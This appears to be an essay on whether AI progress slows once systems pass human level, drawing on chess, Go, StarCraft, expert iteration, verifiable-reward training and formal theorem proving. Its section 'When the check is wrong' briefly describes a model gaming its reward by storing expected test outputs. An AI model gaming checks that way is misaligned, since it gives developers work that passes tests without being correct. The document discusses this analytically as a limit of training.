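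Some of the slowdown may come from a limit of the game. In tests described in *The Stockfish ELO problem*, Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation almost caught up with its neural one when both could examine 256 million positions. The network helped Stockfish find good moves much sooner but didn't raise the level it approached given enough time. Such a ceiling depends on the rules of chess, not on how well humans play.

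### Why chess is a weak test of the catch-up argument

The programs that passed Kasparov's level in 2006 improved each year mostly through deeper and better search, which did not require a growing supply of human examples. Their programmers did use human knowledge, including the value of a knight, rules about king safety and well-known opening moves, but the programs did not learn by imitation. In the toy model of AI progress, almost all of their improvement came from f, the frontier rate, so they had little progress to lose when they overtook the best human. The catch-up argument predicts no slowdown for them.

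Their ratings rose steadily past those of the best human players, which does refute the simpler idea that progress gets harder for any system at human level. Language models are in a different position because much of their ability came from human data. The chess programs that resemble them are those trained to imitate human play, such as Maia-2 and the models trained on Lichess games, and these have stayed within the human range.

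### How wide is the human range?

Chess also figures in an older dispute about how long AI takes to get from the weakest human performance to the best. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drew a line of increasing intelligence with a mouse and a chimpanzee far apart and a "village idiot" right next to Einstein. He argued that people overrate the gap between the last two because they spend their lives comparing humans with one another. In the Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander writes that, on this view, an AI that matched a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

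Katja Grace's evidence points the other way. Besides the 49 years in chess, AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level in draughts, and decades in Go. StarCraft programs took about twenty years to reach even a high professional level. The exception was image recognition, where programs went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

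Alexander found Yudkowsky's reasoning and Grace's data both persuasive, and he tried several ways to reconcile them:

- **Harmful mutations.** Grace's own suggestion is that people differ widely because each generation acquires new mutations, most of which make the brain worse. Breaking a random part of a machine can spoil its performance without showing that the machine was easy to build. Alexander thought that this explained the variation among people but still left the gap between a mouse and an average person looking far larger.
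- **Brains that were not built for chess.** Perhaps evolution gave people powerful brains for moving around and they play chess through a clumsy workaround, as if building a calculator inside a computer game. Small differences in the workaround would then produce large differences in play. Driving, however, uses abilities that evolution did shape, and self-driving cars had also spent years between the worst and best human drivers.
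- **An average of extremes.** A program may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that its overall score lands in the human range. Alexander accepted that this happens but found it odd that the average should land there so often.
- **A wide range after all.** Humans may be so far beyond other animals that there is a lot of room between a poor human performance and Einstein's.

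He leaned towards the last explanation. If it is right, steady progress in AI would take a long time to cross such a wide range, as it did in chess. But evolution produced the whole range quickly, so intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

AlphaZero, which came too late for Alexander's 2017 essay to include, went from random moves past the entire human range in under four hours. Other programs had taken 49 years to cross the same range. Those 49 years reflect how fast researchers and chip makers improved chess programs, and AlphaZero's single training run used their accumulated results. Neither time is a property of the human range itself, so a long crossing is weak evidence that the range is wide.

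Language models reopened the argument about how quickly AI would cross the human range. In 2025 Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He still held that there is a vast space above Einstein, and he dated the village-idiot level to as late as 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1. By that date, models had been in the human range for about a year when he acknowledged his mistake. That seems slow only compared with a jump within days or weeks, which some of his critics remember him and his colleagues predicting.

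One participant in the discussion that followed in effect made the catch-up argument, saying that progress had slowed because examples of outstanding thinking are harder to collect than ordinary writing. Another replied that measured progress had not slowed, since the length of the tasks models could complete had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as before it. A human range that is wide in itself should take any kind of system a long time to cross, whereas a shortage of good examples should slow only systems that learn by imitation. AlphaZero's four hours favour the second explanation, at least in a game where a program can play itself millions of times and the winner is always clear.

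## What changed in Go and StarCraft when programs stopped relying on human games?

Chess programs never learned mainly by imitation, so their progress slowed little when they overtook the best humans. Go is a better test of the catch-up argument. DeepMind built several Go programs that started by copying human games, then one that trained without human games, and rated them all on the same scale.

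### More than thirty years in the human range

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player often has more than 200 legal moves, so a program can't look as far ahead as it can in chess. Programmers also never found a good formula for judging who was winning.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. Early programs rarely played in tournaments, so the 1987 date is rough. She estimates that programs passed the best humans in 2017, so the climb from beginner level took more than 30 years. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, but a newer version then beat the earlier one in 89 games out of 100. The newer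 version was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless he could have won nearly nine in ten games against the version that had just beaten him.

From 2006, Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which originally meant playing out thousands of fast, partly random games from the current position and favouring the moves that won most often. By 2011 a program called Zen had reached the level of a strong amateur. These programs still relied on hand-designed patterns, and professionals beat them comfortably.

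### Four versions of AlphaGo

AlphaGo added neural networks to the search. One network learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to predict the winner from a position. Silver (2016) reported that the networks alone, without looking ahead, played about as well as the best earlier programs, which relied on thousands of simulated games. The full program won 99.8% of its games against other programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, a result that experts had thought was at least a decade away.

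*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares that program with its successors. The ratings come from a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move. GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Version | Best-known result | Use of human games | Chips used in play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | Copied experts, then self-play | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
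| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | Copied experts, then more self-play | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Copied experts, then self-play | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat Master 89–11, 2017 | None | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Lee over several months and the final AlphaGo Zero in about 40 days. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their Elo ratings to tie the scale to human players, because programs that mostly play related programs end up with inflated ratings. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, which would put Lee, one of the best players in the world, near 3,500.

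The programs passed the best humans somewhere around AlphaGo Lee and kept improving at about the same monthly rate, gaining 595 points in the five months before Lee Sedol's match and 1,119 in the ten months after it. AlphaGo Master, which made the larger gain, had started from human games. Copying people first therefore doesn't hold a program at human level, provided that something else drives its improvement afterwards. Master is also the version most like current language models, which learn from human text and then improve through reinforcement learning.

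Better network design explains much of Master's lead over AlphaGo Lee. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 points, and merging the move-predicting and winner-predicting networks into one added about 600 more. Together, the two gains roughly equal the gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master.

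### One network design, two kinds of teacher

The difference between Master and Zero doesn't isolate the effect of human games either, because Master also used hand-designed features. DeepMind ran a cleaner experiment with a smaller version of Zero.

AlphaGo Zero started by playing at random. Before each move it ran 1,600 search simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds, and training adjusted its network to match the moves the search preferred and to predict the winner. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. DeepMind then trained a second network of the same design for three days on games from KGS, an online Go server, to predict the moves of the human players, most of whom were amateurs. In the matches, both networks used the same kind of search.

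| | Network trained on human games | Network trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | Ahead at first | Ahead within 24 hours |

Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at predicting the winners of professional games, but their table shows that it had the higher error. A network that gave both players an even chance in every game would have an error of 0.25.

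The self-play program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the same conditions as the match against Lee Sedol.

Training on human games gave a faster start, as the catch-up argument predicts, but the advantage lasted less than a day. The human-trained network ended up weaker than the self-play network, although it was better at predicting people's moves, which was the task it had trained on. The self-play network chose a different move from professionals about half the time.

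Self-play also led AlphaGo Zero to learn skills in a different order than people do. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. But it was slow to learn ladders, long forced capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons.

The program could easily do without human games because simulating Go takes little compute. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000 games, and the program played 27 times as many in three days. The human-trained network might also have done better if it had learned from stronger players, though there are far fewer recorded games by professionals than by amateurs.

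Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That is fair for human games and strategy, but people still supplied the rules, the scoring method, the fact that a rotated board is the same position, and the network design.

### Why DeepMind kept the human games in StarCraft

StarCraft is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, thinks that programs could beat a novice from the game's release in 1998. No program reached a high professional level until December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against MaNa, who had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. Korzekwa cautions that the comparison depends on how fast the program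 is allowed to issue commands, since a machine can click far faster than a person.

The final version of DeepMind's StarCraft program, described in 2019, played on the public online ladder with limits on its speed. After training only to imitate human games, it ranked above about 84% of human players. Further training by self-play raised that to 99.8%.

DeepMind ran the self-play in what it called a league. A program that only plays its latest self can cycle through strategies, forgetting how to beat one as it learns to beat another. DeepMind therefore kept old versions as opponents and trained other agents just to find and exploit the main agents' weaknesses.

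DeepMind kept using human games for StarCraft because learning from scratch went badly. AlphaStar chose among roughly 10^26 possible actions at each step, and a player that acts at random almost never builds a working economy, so a program learns very little from games between two such players. In Go, even random players fill the board and produce a winner, which gives the program something to learn from at the start. After the imitation stage, DeepMind continued to use human games by penalising AlphaStar for drifting too far from human play and by having it practise a range of human openings.

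In the toy model of AI progress, AlphaGo Zero's frontier rate f was large from the start. AlphaStar's was close to zero until copying human play made it good enough to learn usefully from its own games. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that learning from others builds the ability to discover.

AlphaStar did not clearly pass the best humans. By one estimate it used about 60,000 years of self-play, more than 2,500 times what a professional could have played by age 35, even with 16 hours of practice a day from birth. Some strong players suspect that its results levelled off because the top league has only about 1,000 players worldwide, so the same people met it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. The program's weights stayed fixed, so it could not adapt between games.

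### Did progress in Go slow down after human level?

DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, took about 41 years of TPU time to learn Go. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the method, took about 74 years of GPU time. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) presented KataGo, which also started from random play and overtook ELF with about 1.4 years of GPU time, roughly a fiftieth as much. KataGo won 60% to 64% of the games in three 400-game matches against ELF.

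Much of the saving came from learning more from each game. A self-play program normally learns only who won. KataGo also learned to predict the final score and who would control each of the 361 points on the board, so if it lost because it misjudged one corner, training corrected that mistake directly. This change alone saved about 40% of the computation needed to reach a given strength. Human knowledge of Go was also still useful, even though human games no longer were. Giving the network a few hand-designed inputs, such as markers for ladders, saved about 35%.

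Wu tested six such changes by removing each in turn from runs of about two days, which reached roughly professional strength. The results also show how quickly KataGo was improving at that point. The run without the score and territory predictions ended 190 points below the full version. The full version had reached that lower rating with 1/1.65 of the computation, so the last 65% increase in computation added 190 points, or about 260 points per doubling. The other five tests give between 165 and 260 points per doubling.

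Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, read AlphaGo Zero's ratings off DeepMind's graph of the three-day training run. Between hours 15 and 40, the program rose from about 2,400, around the level of the thousandth-best human, to about 4,000, somewhat above the best human. That is more than 1,100 points per doubling of training time. The final version trained for 40 days, 24 times as long as 40 hours, and reached 5,185, gaining the last 1,185 points at about 260 per doubling. Taken at face value, these figures imply that progress slowed to about a quarter of its former rate just above human level.

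Several things make the drop look bigger than it was. The three-day run used a smaller network, which learns quickly at first but has less room to improve. Developers also shrink the weight adjustments partway through training, which can produce a burst of improvement unrelated to the program's level. Greenblatt gives both as reasons to distrust comparisons within one run, and notes that the final version seems to have needed more computation to reach the same ratings. KataGo gained only 165 to 260 points per doubling around professional strength, about the same as AlphaGo Zero gained far above that level. Silver and colleagues describe the learning as smooth throughout.

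Once a network predicts human moves as well as possible, more training on human games adds nothing. A self-play program can keep improving, even if each doubling of computing power helps less than the last, because its opponent is always as strong as it is. How fast it improves then depends on how fast its computing power grows. The computing power used for AI training as a whole is estimated to double every six months. At that pace, a Go program that gained 200 points per doubling would gain 400 points a year, compared with about 50 a year for chess programs after they passed the human champion. That rate could not last indefinitely, since no program can improve on perfect play.

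### How an amateur can beat a superhuman program

A rating averages a program's results against ordinary opponents, so it is a poor measure of how the program would do against unusual ones. In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo Zero, says that AlphaGo had blind spots and that its developers needed the best human players to find them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a deliberate search for such weaknesses. The researchers chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program, and it already had protection against some known weaknesses. They trained an attacking program with KataGo's own methods but rewarded it only for beating KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

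The attacker was so bad at Go that ordinary amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it was too late. People could learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng, Pelrine and co-authors tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

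KataGo is far better than any human in almost every position a normal game produces, but worse than a competent amateur in a few that self-play hardly ever reached, such as those with large rings of stones. So when it passed human level depends on whether the test is an ordinary match or an opponent looking for its weaknesses. Training on human games might not have fixed this weakness, since people rarely build such rings either. But a person who loses this way once will probably spot the danger the next time, whereas KataGo needed new training.

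### The human frontier moved too

Go players now study with programs stronger than any human teacher. The robotics researcher Eric Jang told the Dwarkesh Podcast that most players who practise against AI use KataGo. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the professionals' moves barely changed for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Moves that nobody had played before also became more common and improved in quality.

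The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement, but it's hard to think of another cause as large. In the terms of the Nelson–Phelps growth model, programs were the follower until they overtook people, who then began copying them. People remained far behind, though. AlphaGo Zero was already about 1,700 points above the rating implied by Lee Sedol's match.

### Are language models like the Go programs before AlphaGo?

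Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different kind of AI, which learns more like the human brain, eventually will. He guesses that training it to human level might take only one gaming graphics card. He thinks that once such a system did anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take between zero and 30 person-years of further research.

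Greenblatt objected that programs had taken many years to cross the human range in chess and Go. Byrnes answered with an analogy he called imperfect. He compared language models to the Go engines before AlphaGo, which were useful but stuck below the best players, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors.

Greenblatt thought the analogy favoured his side. If it holds, language models will do a large share of human work before the new kind of AI arrives, and the new kind will then need a year or two and enormous computing power to beat the best people. The history of Go supports him on computing power. AlphaGo Fan needed 176 GPUs just to play, and KataGo's fiftyfold reduction in computing came after programs were already superhuman. But Wu reports that people have since used KataGo's code to train programs from scratch to strong amateur level in days on a single GPU, so something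 like Byrnes's small machine did arrive in Go, though only after the big ones.

One weakness of the analogy is that the older Go engines relied on search and hand-designed patterns, whereas language models learned mostly by imitation and now also improve through reinforcement learning. That makes language models more like AlphaGo Fan or Master, which both beat professionals, than like Zen. Byrnes's case therefore depends on his separate belief that reinforcement learning on checkable rewards won't take language models far enough.

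Go also gives us little information about how quickly the new kind of AI would learn. AlphaGo Zero could skip human data because it could play millions of games in a perfect simulation, and nobody has a perfect simulation of running a company. Byrnes would reply that people learn to run companies without one. But then his new AI would have to learn from far less experience than AlphaGo Zero did, and AlphaGo Zero's rapid improvement is poor evidence that the new AI could do that.

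Greenblatt doubts that AI in general would improve as quickly as Go programs did. He estimates that AlphaZero-style programs gained two to four standard deviations of human Go skill for each tenfold increase in computing power. For AI systems at the level of top human experts, he expects a gain of about 1.2. He discusses the broader question in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, which he calls more speculative than his usual posts. He suggests defining "strongly superhuman" as three standard deviations above the best human. Getting there from the best human's level would take 6 to 30 times as much computing power at the Go rates and about 300 times as much at the slower rate. If computing power doubled every six months and algorithms did not improve, that would take about 1 to 2.5 years at the Go rates and just over 4 years at the slower rate.

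## How do checkable rewards take a system past its human examples?

AlphaGo Zero could go beyond human play because the rules of Go determine who has won. Something similar works wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one. Most people need a while to find two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and confirm the answer. A system can make many attempts, keep the ones that pass the check and train on those, so it doesn't need a teacher better than itself. How far it gets depends on the quality of the check and on whether it ever produces an attempt that passes.

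### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named one version of this loop expert iteration. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to join two opposite edges of the board with a chain of stones. The loop has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part, the apprentice, is a neural network that proposes a move without looking ahead. The slow part, the expert, is a search that plays out thousands of continuations before choosing. One round goes like this:

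1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which produces a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position, using the apprentice's suggestions to decide which moves to examine first.
3. A training program adjusts the apprentice to predict the expert's choices.
4. The expert starts using the improved apprentice as its guide, and the next round begins.

The third step is ordinary imitation learning, except that the demonstrator is the system itself with more time to think. In the Hex experiment, the first expert was a plain search that simulated 10,000 games before each move. After training on 400,000 of the search's choices, the network won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. Anthony and colleagues then put the network inside the search. The combination beat the plain search in 97% of games, although consulting the network halved the search's speed. A plain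 search with twice as many simulations won only 56%, a gain of about 40 Elo points compared with about 600 from adding the network.

The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program with a lot of hand-written Hex knowledge, in 75% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. A later version of MoHex was stronger. DeepMind independently developed the same loop for AlphaGo Zero and used roughly 100,000 times as much computation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero used the loop to reach superhuman play in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, within 24 hours.

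Anthony and colleagues identify two quantities that control how fast the loop improves. One is the expert's lead over the apprentice, and the other is how much of that lead the apprentice fails to absorb. So, roughly,

gain per round = expert's lead − loss in copying

Suppose the search plays 300 Elo points above the network that guides it, and the retrained network falls 100 points short of the search. The network then gains 200 points. If the search's lead later shrinks to 120 points, the network gains only 20, and if the lead shrinks to 100, the network stops improving.

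The search's lead over the network shrinks when the network already predicts most of what a search of that size would find. Developers can then run a longer search, or build a larger network that copies the search's results more accurately. Neither helps much once play is close to perfect, because there is little left to find. None of these limits depends on how well people play.

### The loop without a referee

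Iterated distillation and amplification, proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, extends the idea beyond games. In the amplification step, a model spends far more time on a question than usual, or splits it among many copies of itself. In the distillation step, developers train the model to give the resulting answer directly. The improved model then takes on harder questions. Forethought's essay calls this the core idea behind making demonstrations that are better than human ones.

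Every simulated game of Hex ends in a win or a loss under the rules, so the search can show that the apprentice's preferred move loses. A model that thinks about a legal case for a week may fix its slips and follow arguments further, but nothing outside the model corrects a mistake it makes every time, and training on the result would reinforce that mistake. Voting among copies of one model has the same weakness.

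### Checkable answers for language models

The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). For code, the program runs a set of tests.

In a common version, the model writes 16 attempts at a problem, the checker marks them, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt scores 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. The program then makes every step of the above-average attempts more likely and every step of the others less likely. Because each attempt gets a single score, a useless detour in a correct solution is also rewarded, and this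 error averages out only over many repetitions.

If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 tries. At 0.01%, the chance is about one in 600. Language models need to train on human text first because a network with random weights would practically never write a correct solution.

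DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from January 2025, showed how much the method could do after ordinary pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek took a base model and skipped the stage in which models normally imitate worked solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, DeepSeek rewarded the model only for correct results and for following a set format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

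R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of clear, conversational reasoning at the start and further rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, less than two points above R1-Zero. On this test, demonstrations of how to reason added little once the model was trained on answers that could be checked. The base model had still learned its mathematics from people, who also wrote the practice problems and their answers.

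In 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Ring-Zero* with a trillion-weight model. The second row of the table shows a step much like expert iteration. The researchers had the trained model solve each problem several times, picked the shortest correct solution, had the model cut anything redundant, and trained the original base model on the result.

| Stage of training | AIME 2026 | IMOAnswerBench (olympiad problems) |
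|---|---|---|
| First round of reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 59.3% |
| Base model trained on the shortened solutions | 88.1% | 63.8% |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 92.5% | 72.7% |
| Best closed model in the comparison (GPT-5.5) | 98.3% | 91.4% |

A version with about a tenth as many weights reached only 65.3% on AIME 2026 after the first round. Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit disproportionately because they can draw on more knowledge from pre-training when they explore. Strong students can solve all of these competition problems, so the scores are evidence that a model can approach expert level without expert demonstrations, but not that it can go beyond it.

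### AlphaProof and the proof checker

A correct final number doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, offers a stricter check. The user states a theorem and builds the proof from small steps called tactics, and Lean accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by a method close to AlphaZero's. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A network with 3 billion weights first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. After that, it learned from its own attempts. A search guided by the network tried sequences of tactics, and the network trained on what Lean accepted. The system lost one point for each tactic, which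 favoured short proofs.

A theorem prover needs many theorems to practise on, whereas a chess program can always start from the same position. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million Lean statements. The translations did not have to be faithful, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof could learn from by proving or disproving it. This training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days.

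For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during testing. A language model wrote many variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on those until it could prove the original. The table shows how much this extra training improved its results on past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates.

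| Computing per problem | Relative to the first row | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 1× | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 360× | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, practising on variants | 36,000× | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, practising on variants | 360,000× | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even though the check never fails here, the computation needed for further gains grows quickly. Raising the share of IMO problems solved from a third to a little under three-fifths took 360,000 times as much computation per problem.

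At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It took two to three days on each. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. Other provers have since gone further. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that one system solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam and two others solved all 12.

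Hubert and colleagues also point out a limit of the method. Competition problems use a fixed library of mathematical concepts, whereas researchers keep adding new ones. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that a new definition is fruitful.

### New ability, or old ability made reliable?

Reinforcement learning may depend on human data more than it seems if it only makes a model better at things it can already do sometimes. Yue and colleagues tested whether it has this limit by giving models many attempts at each problem before and after training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

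The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts, was small. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models solved more in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The base models would also have been quite likely to write the trained models' solutions.

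An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each problem on 2% of attempts, and after training it solves 60% of the problems on 70% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 42%, while its pass@256 falls from 99% to 60%.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve. A student with a stronger teacher picked up new patterns of reasoning, while a model learning from a checker mostly reweighted the patterns it already had. That supports the catch-up argument, because a model can learn by distillation only while a stronger teacher exists.

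Some of the base models' late successes may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would get a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) gives a similar reason for not treating large-k pass rates as a perfect measure of reasoning. But Yue and colleagues inspected some solutions by hand and found sound reasoning for most of the hard problems the base models had solved. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely passes the tests.

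Later experiments found that training does let models solve some new problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model past the abilities of its base model when the tasks come in a planned order. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed in 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, but the total hid this gain because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems as training continued. Part of the gain could be chance. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all of its first 256 attempts, and a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256 without further training.

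*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on a puzzle that the base model almost never solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Chess offers a cleaner test because an engine can grade every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games from Lichess, then on worked lines of play, then by reinforcement learning on puzzles with one right answer. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to play correct moves it already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also made wrong moves more likely. This helps explain why pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is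 correct, barely changed in the larger models.

The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained to imitate solutions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable at problems it could already solve. At the trillion-weight scale, Tang and colleagues saw an early phase that widened the range of problems the model could solve, followed by a longer phase that refined its performance within that range.

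The sharpening that Yue and colleagues found is real and common, but it isn't the whole effect, and it matters less for the catch-up argument than it seems to. A model that writes a correct proof once in a million attempts technically contains the proof, but nobody could get it out. Sharpening also compounds over a long task. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this case with theory and experiments, arguing that practice on solvable sub-tasks builds long chains of reasoning that the base model never produced.

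The system still depends on human data, because a model can amplify only what it sometimes produces. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, models that had learned human play better before reinforcement learning ended up stronger, and those that had trained on more human games also improved faster. AlphaStar needed human games in the same way. A good stock of human examples therefore raises the frontier rate f, even though none of them is above the human frontier.

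### The price of a one-bit answer

A pass-or-fail check returns at most one bit of information per attempt, the amount in a fair coin toss. If an attempt passes with probability p, the average information is

information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

which is one bit at p = 50% and only 0.08 bits at p = 1%. Tasks well beyond a model's ability therefore teach it very little per attempt.

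This gets much worse as tasks get longer. The table compares what a learner can get from a month of its own attempts with what it can get from a recording of an expert's month, assuming the expert makes one useful decision a minute, or 9,600 in a working month of 160 hours.

| Length of task | Attempts in a working month | Most bits from pass-or-fail checks | Expert decisions to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
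| One minute | 9,600 | 9,600 | 9,600 |
| One hour | 160 | 160 | 9,600 |
| One day | 20 | 20 | 9,600 |
| One month | 1 | 1 | 9,600 |

Collecting 9,600 results on month-long tasks takes 800 years of work. A developer can run 9,600 copies in parallel and finish in a month, but pays for 9,600 times as much computing as a single attempt needs. Models that work 50 times faster than people would cut the month to about three hours without changing the ratio between the rows. The longer the task, the greater the advantage of copying over trial and error, so the slowdown after human examples run out should be worst for long projects.

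A system can learn more from each attempt if developers check parts of the work. KataGo, a Go program, did this by learning to predict which player would end up with each point on the board. A software project can have tests for each component. But someone has to know what good partial work looks like, and a project that passes every partial test can still fail as a whole.

An unreliable environment also makes rewards less accurate. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) consider an AI system that buys supplies online in six steps, from finding sellers to confirming delivery. If factors outside the system's control make each step fail 10% of the time, a system that makes every decision correctly will still succeed only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). In the other 47% of attempts, training would steer it away from decisions that were right.

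### When the check is wrong

A model rewarded for passing a check learns whatever passes it. If the tests for a program cover only three inputs, a model can pass by storing the three expected outputs. Errors in the check do the most damage on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 2% of its rewarded attempts are wrong. On problems so hard that it is right only 1% of the time, two-thirds of its rewarded attempts are wrong, so training mostly teaches it to produce wrong answers that pass.

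Tang and colleagues faced this trade-off as their problems became harder. Simple matching rules could no longer identify correct answers that came in several forms, so they had another language model compare each response with a reference answer instead. This works only when someone has the reference answer. Ding and Wang argue more generally that an imperfect checker limits how far any system can improve by training on its own verified work.

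Training on checkable rewards also requires a supply of tasks, and people write most of them today. AlphaProof's translation step turned each human problem into 80 formal ones on average, producing 80 million in total. Buying that many at $200 each, the low end of what suppliers quoted to Epoch AI's newsletter, would have cost $16 billion. Few other fields have a similar tool for generating tasks. Tasks must be hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough for some attempts to succeed, so a developer needs new ones each time the model improves.

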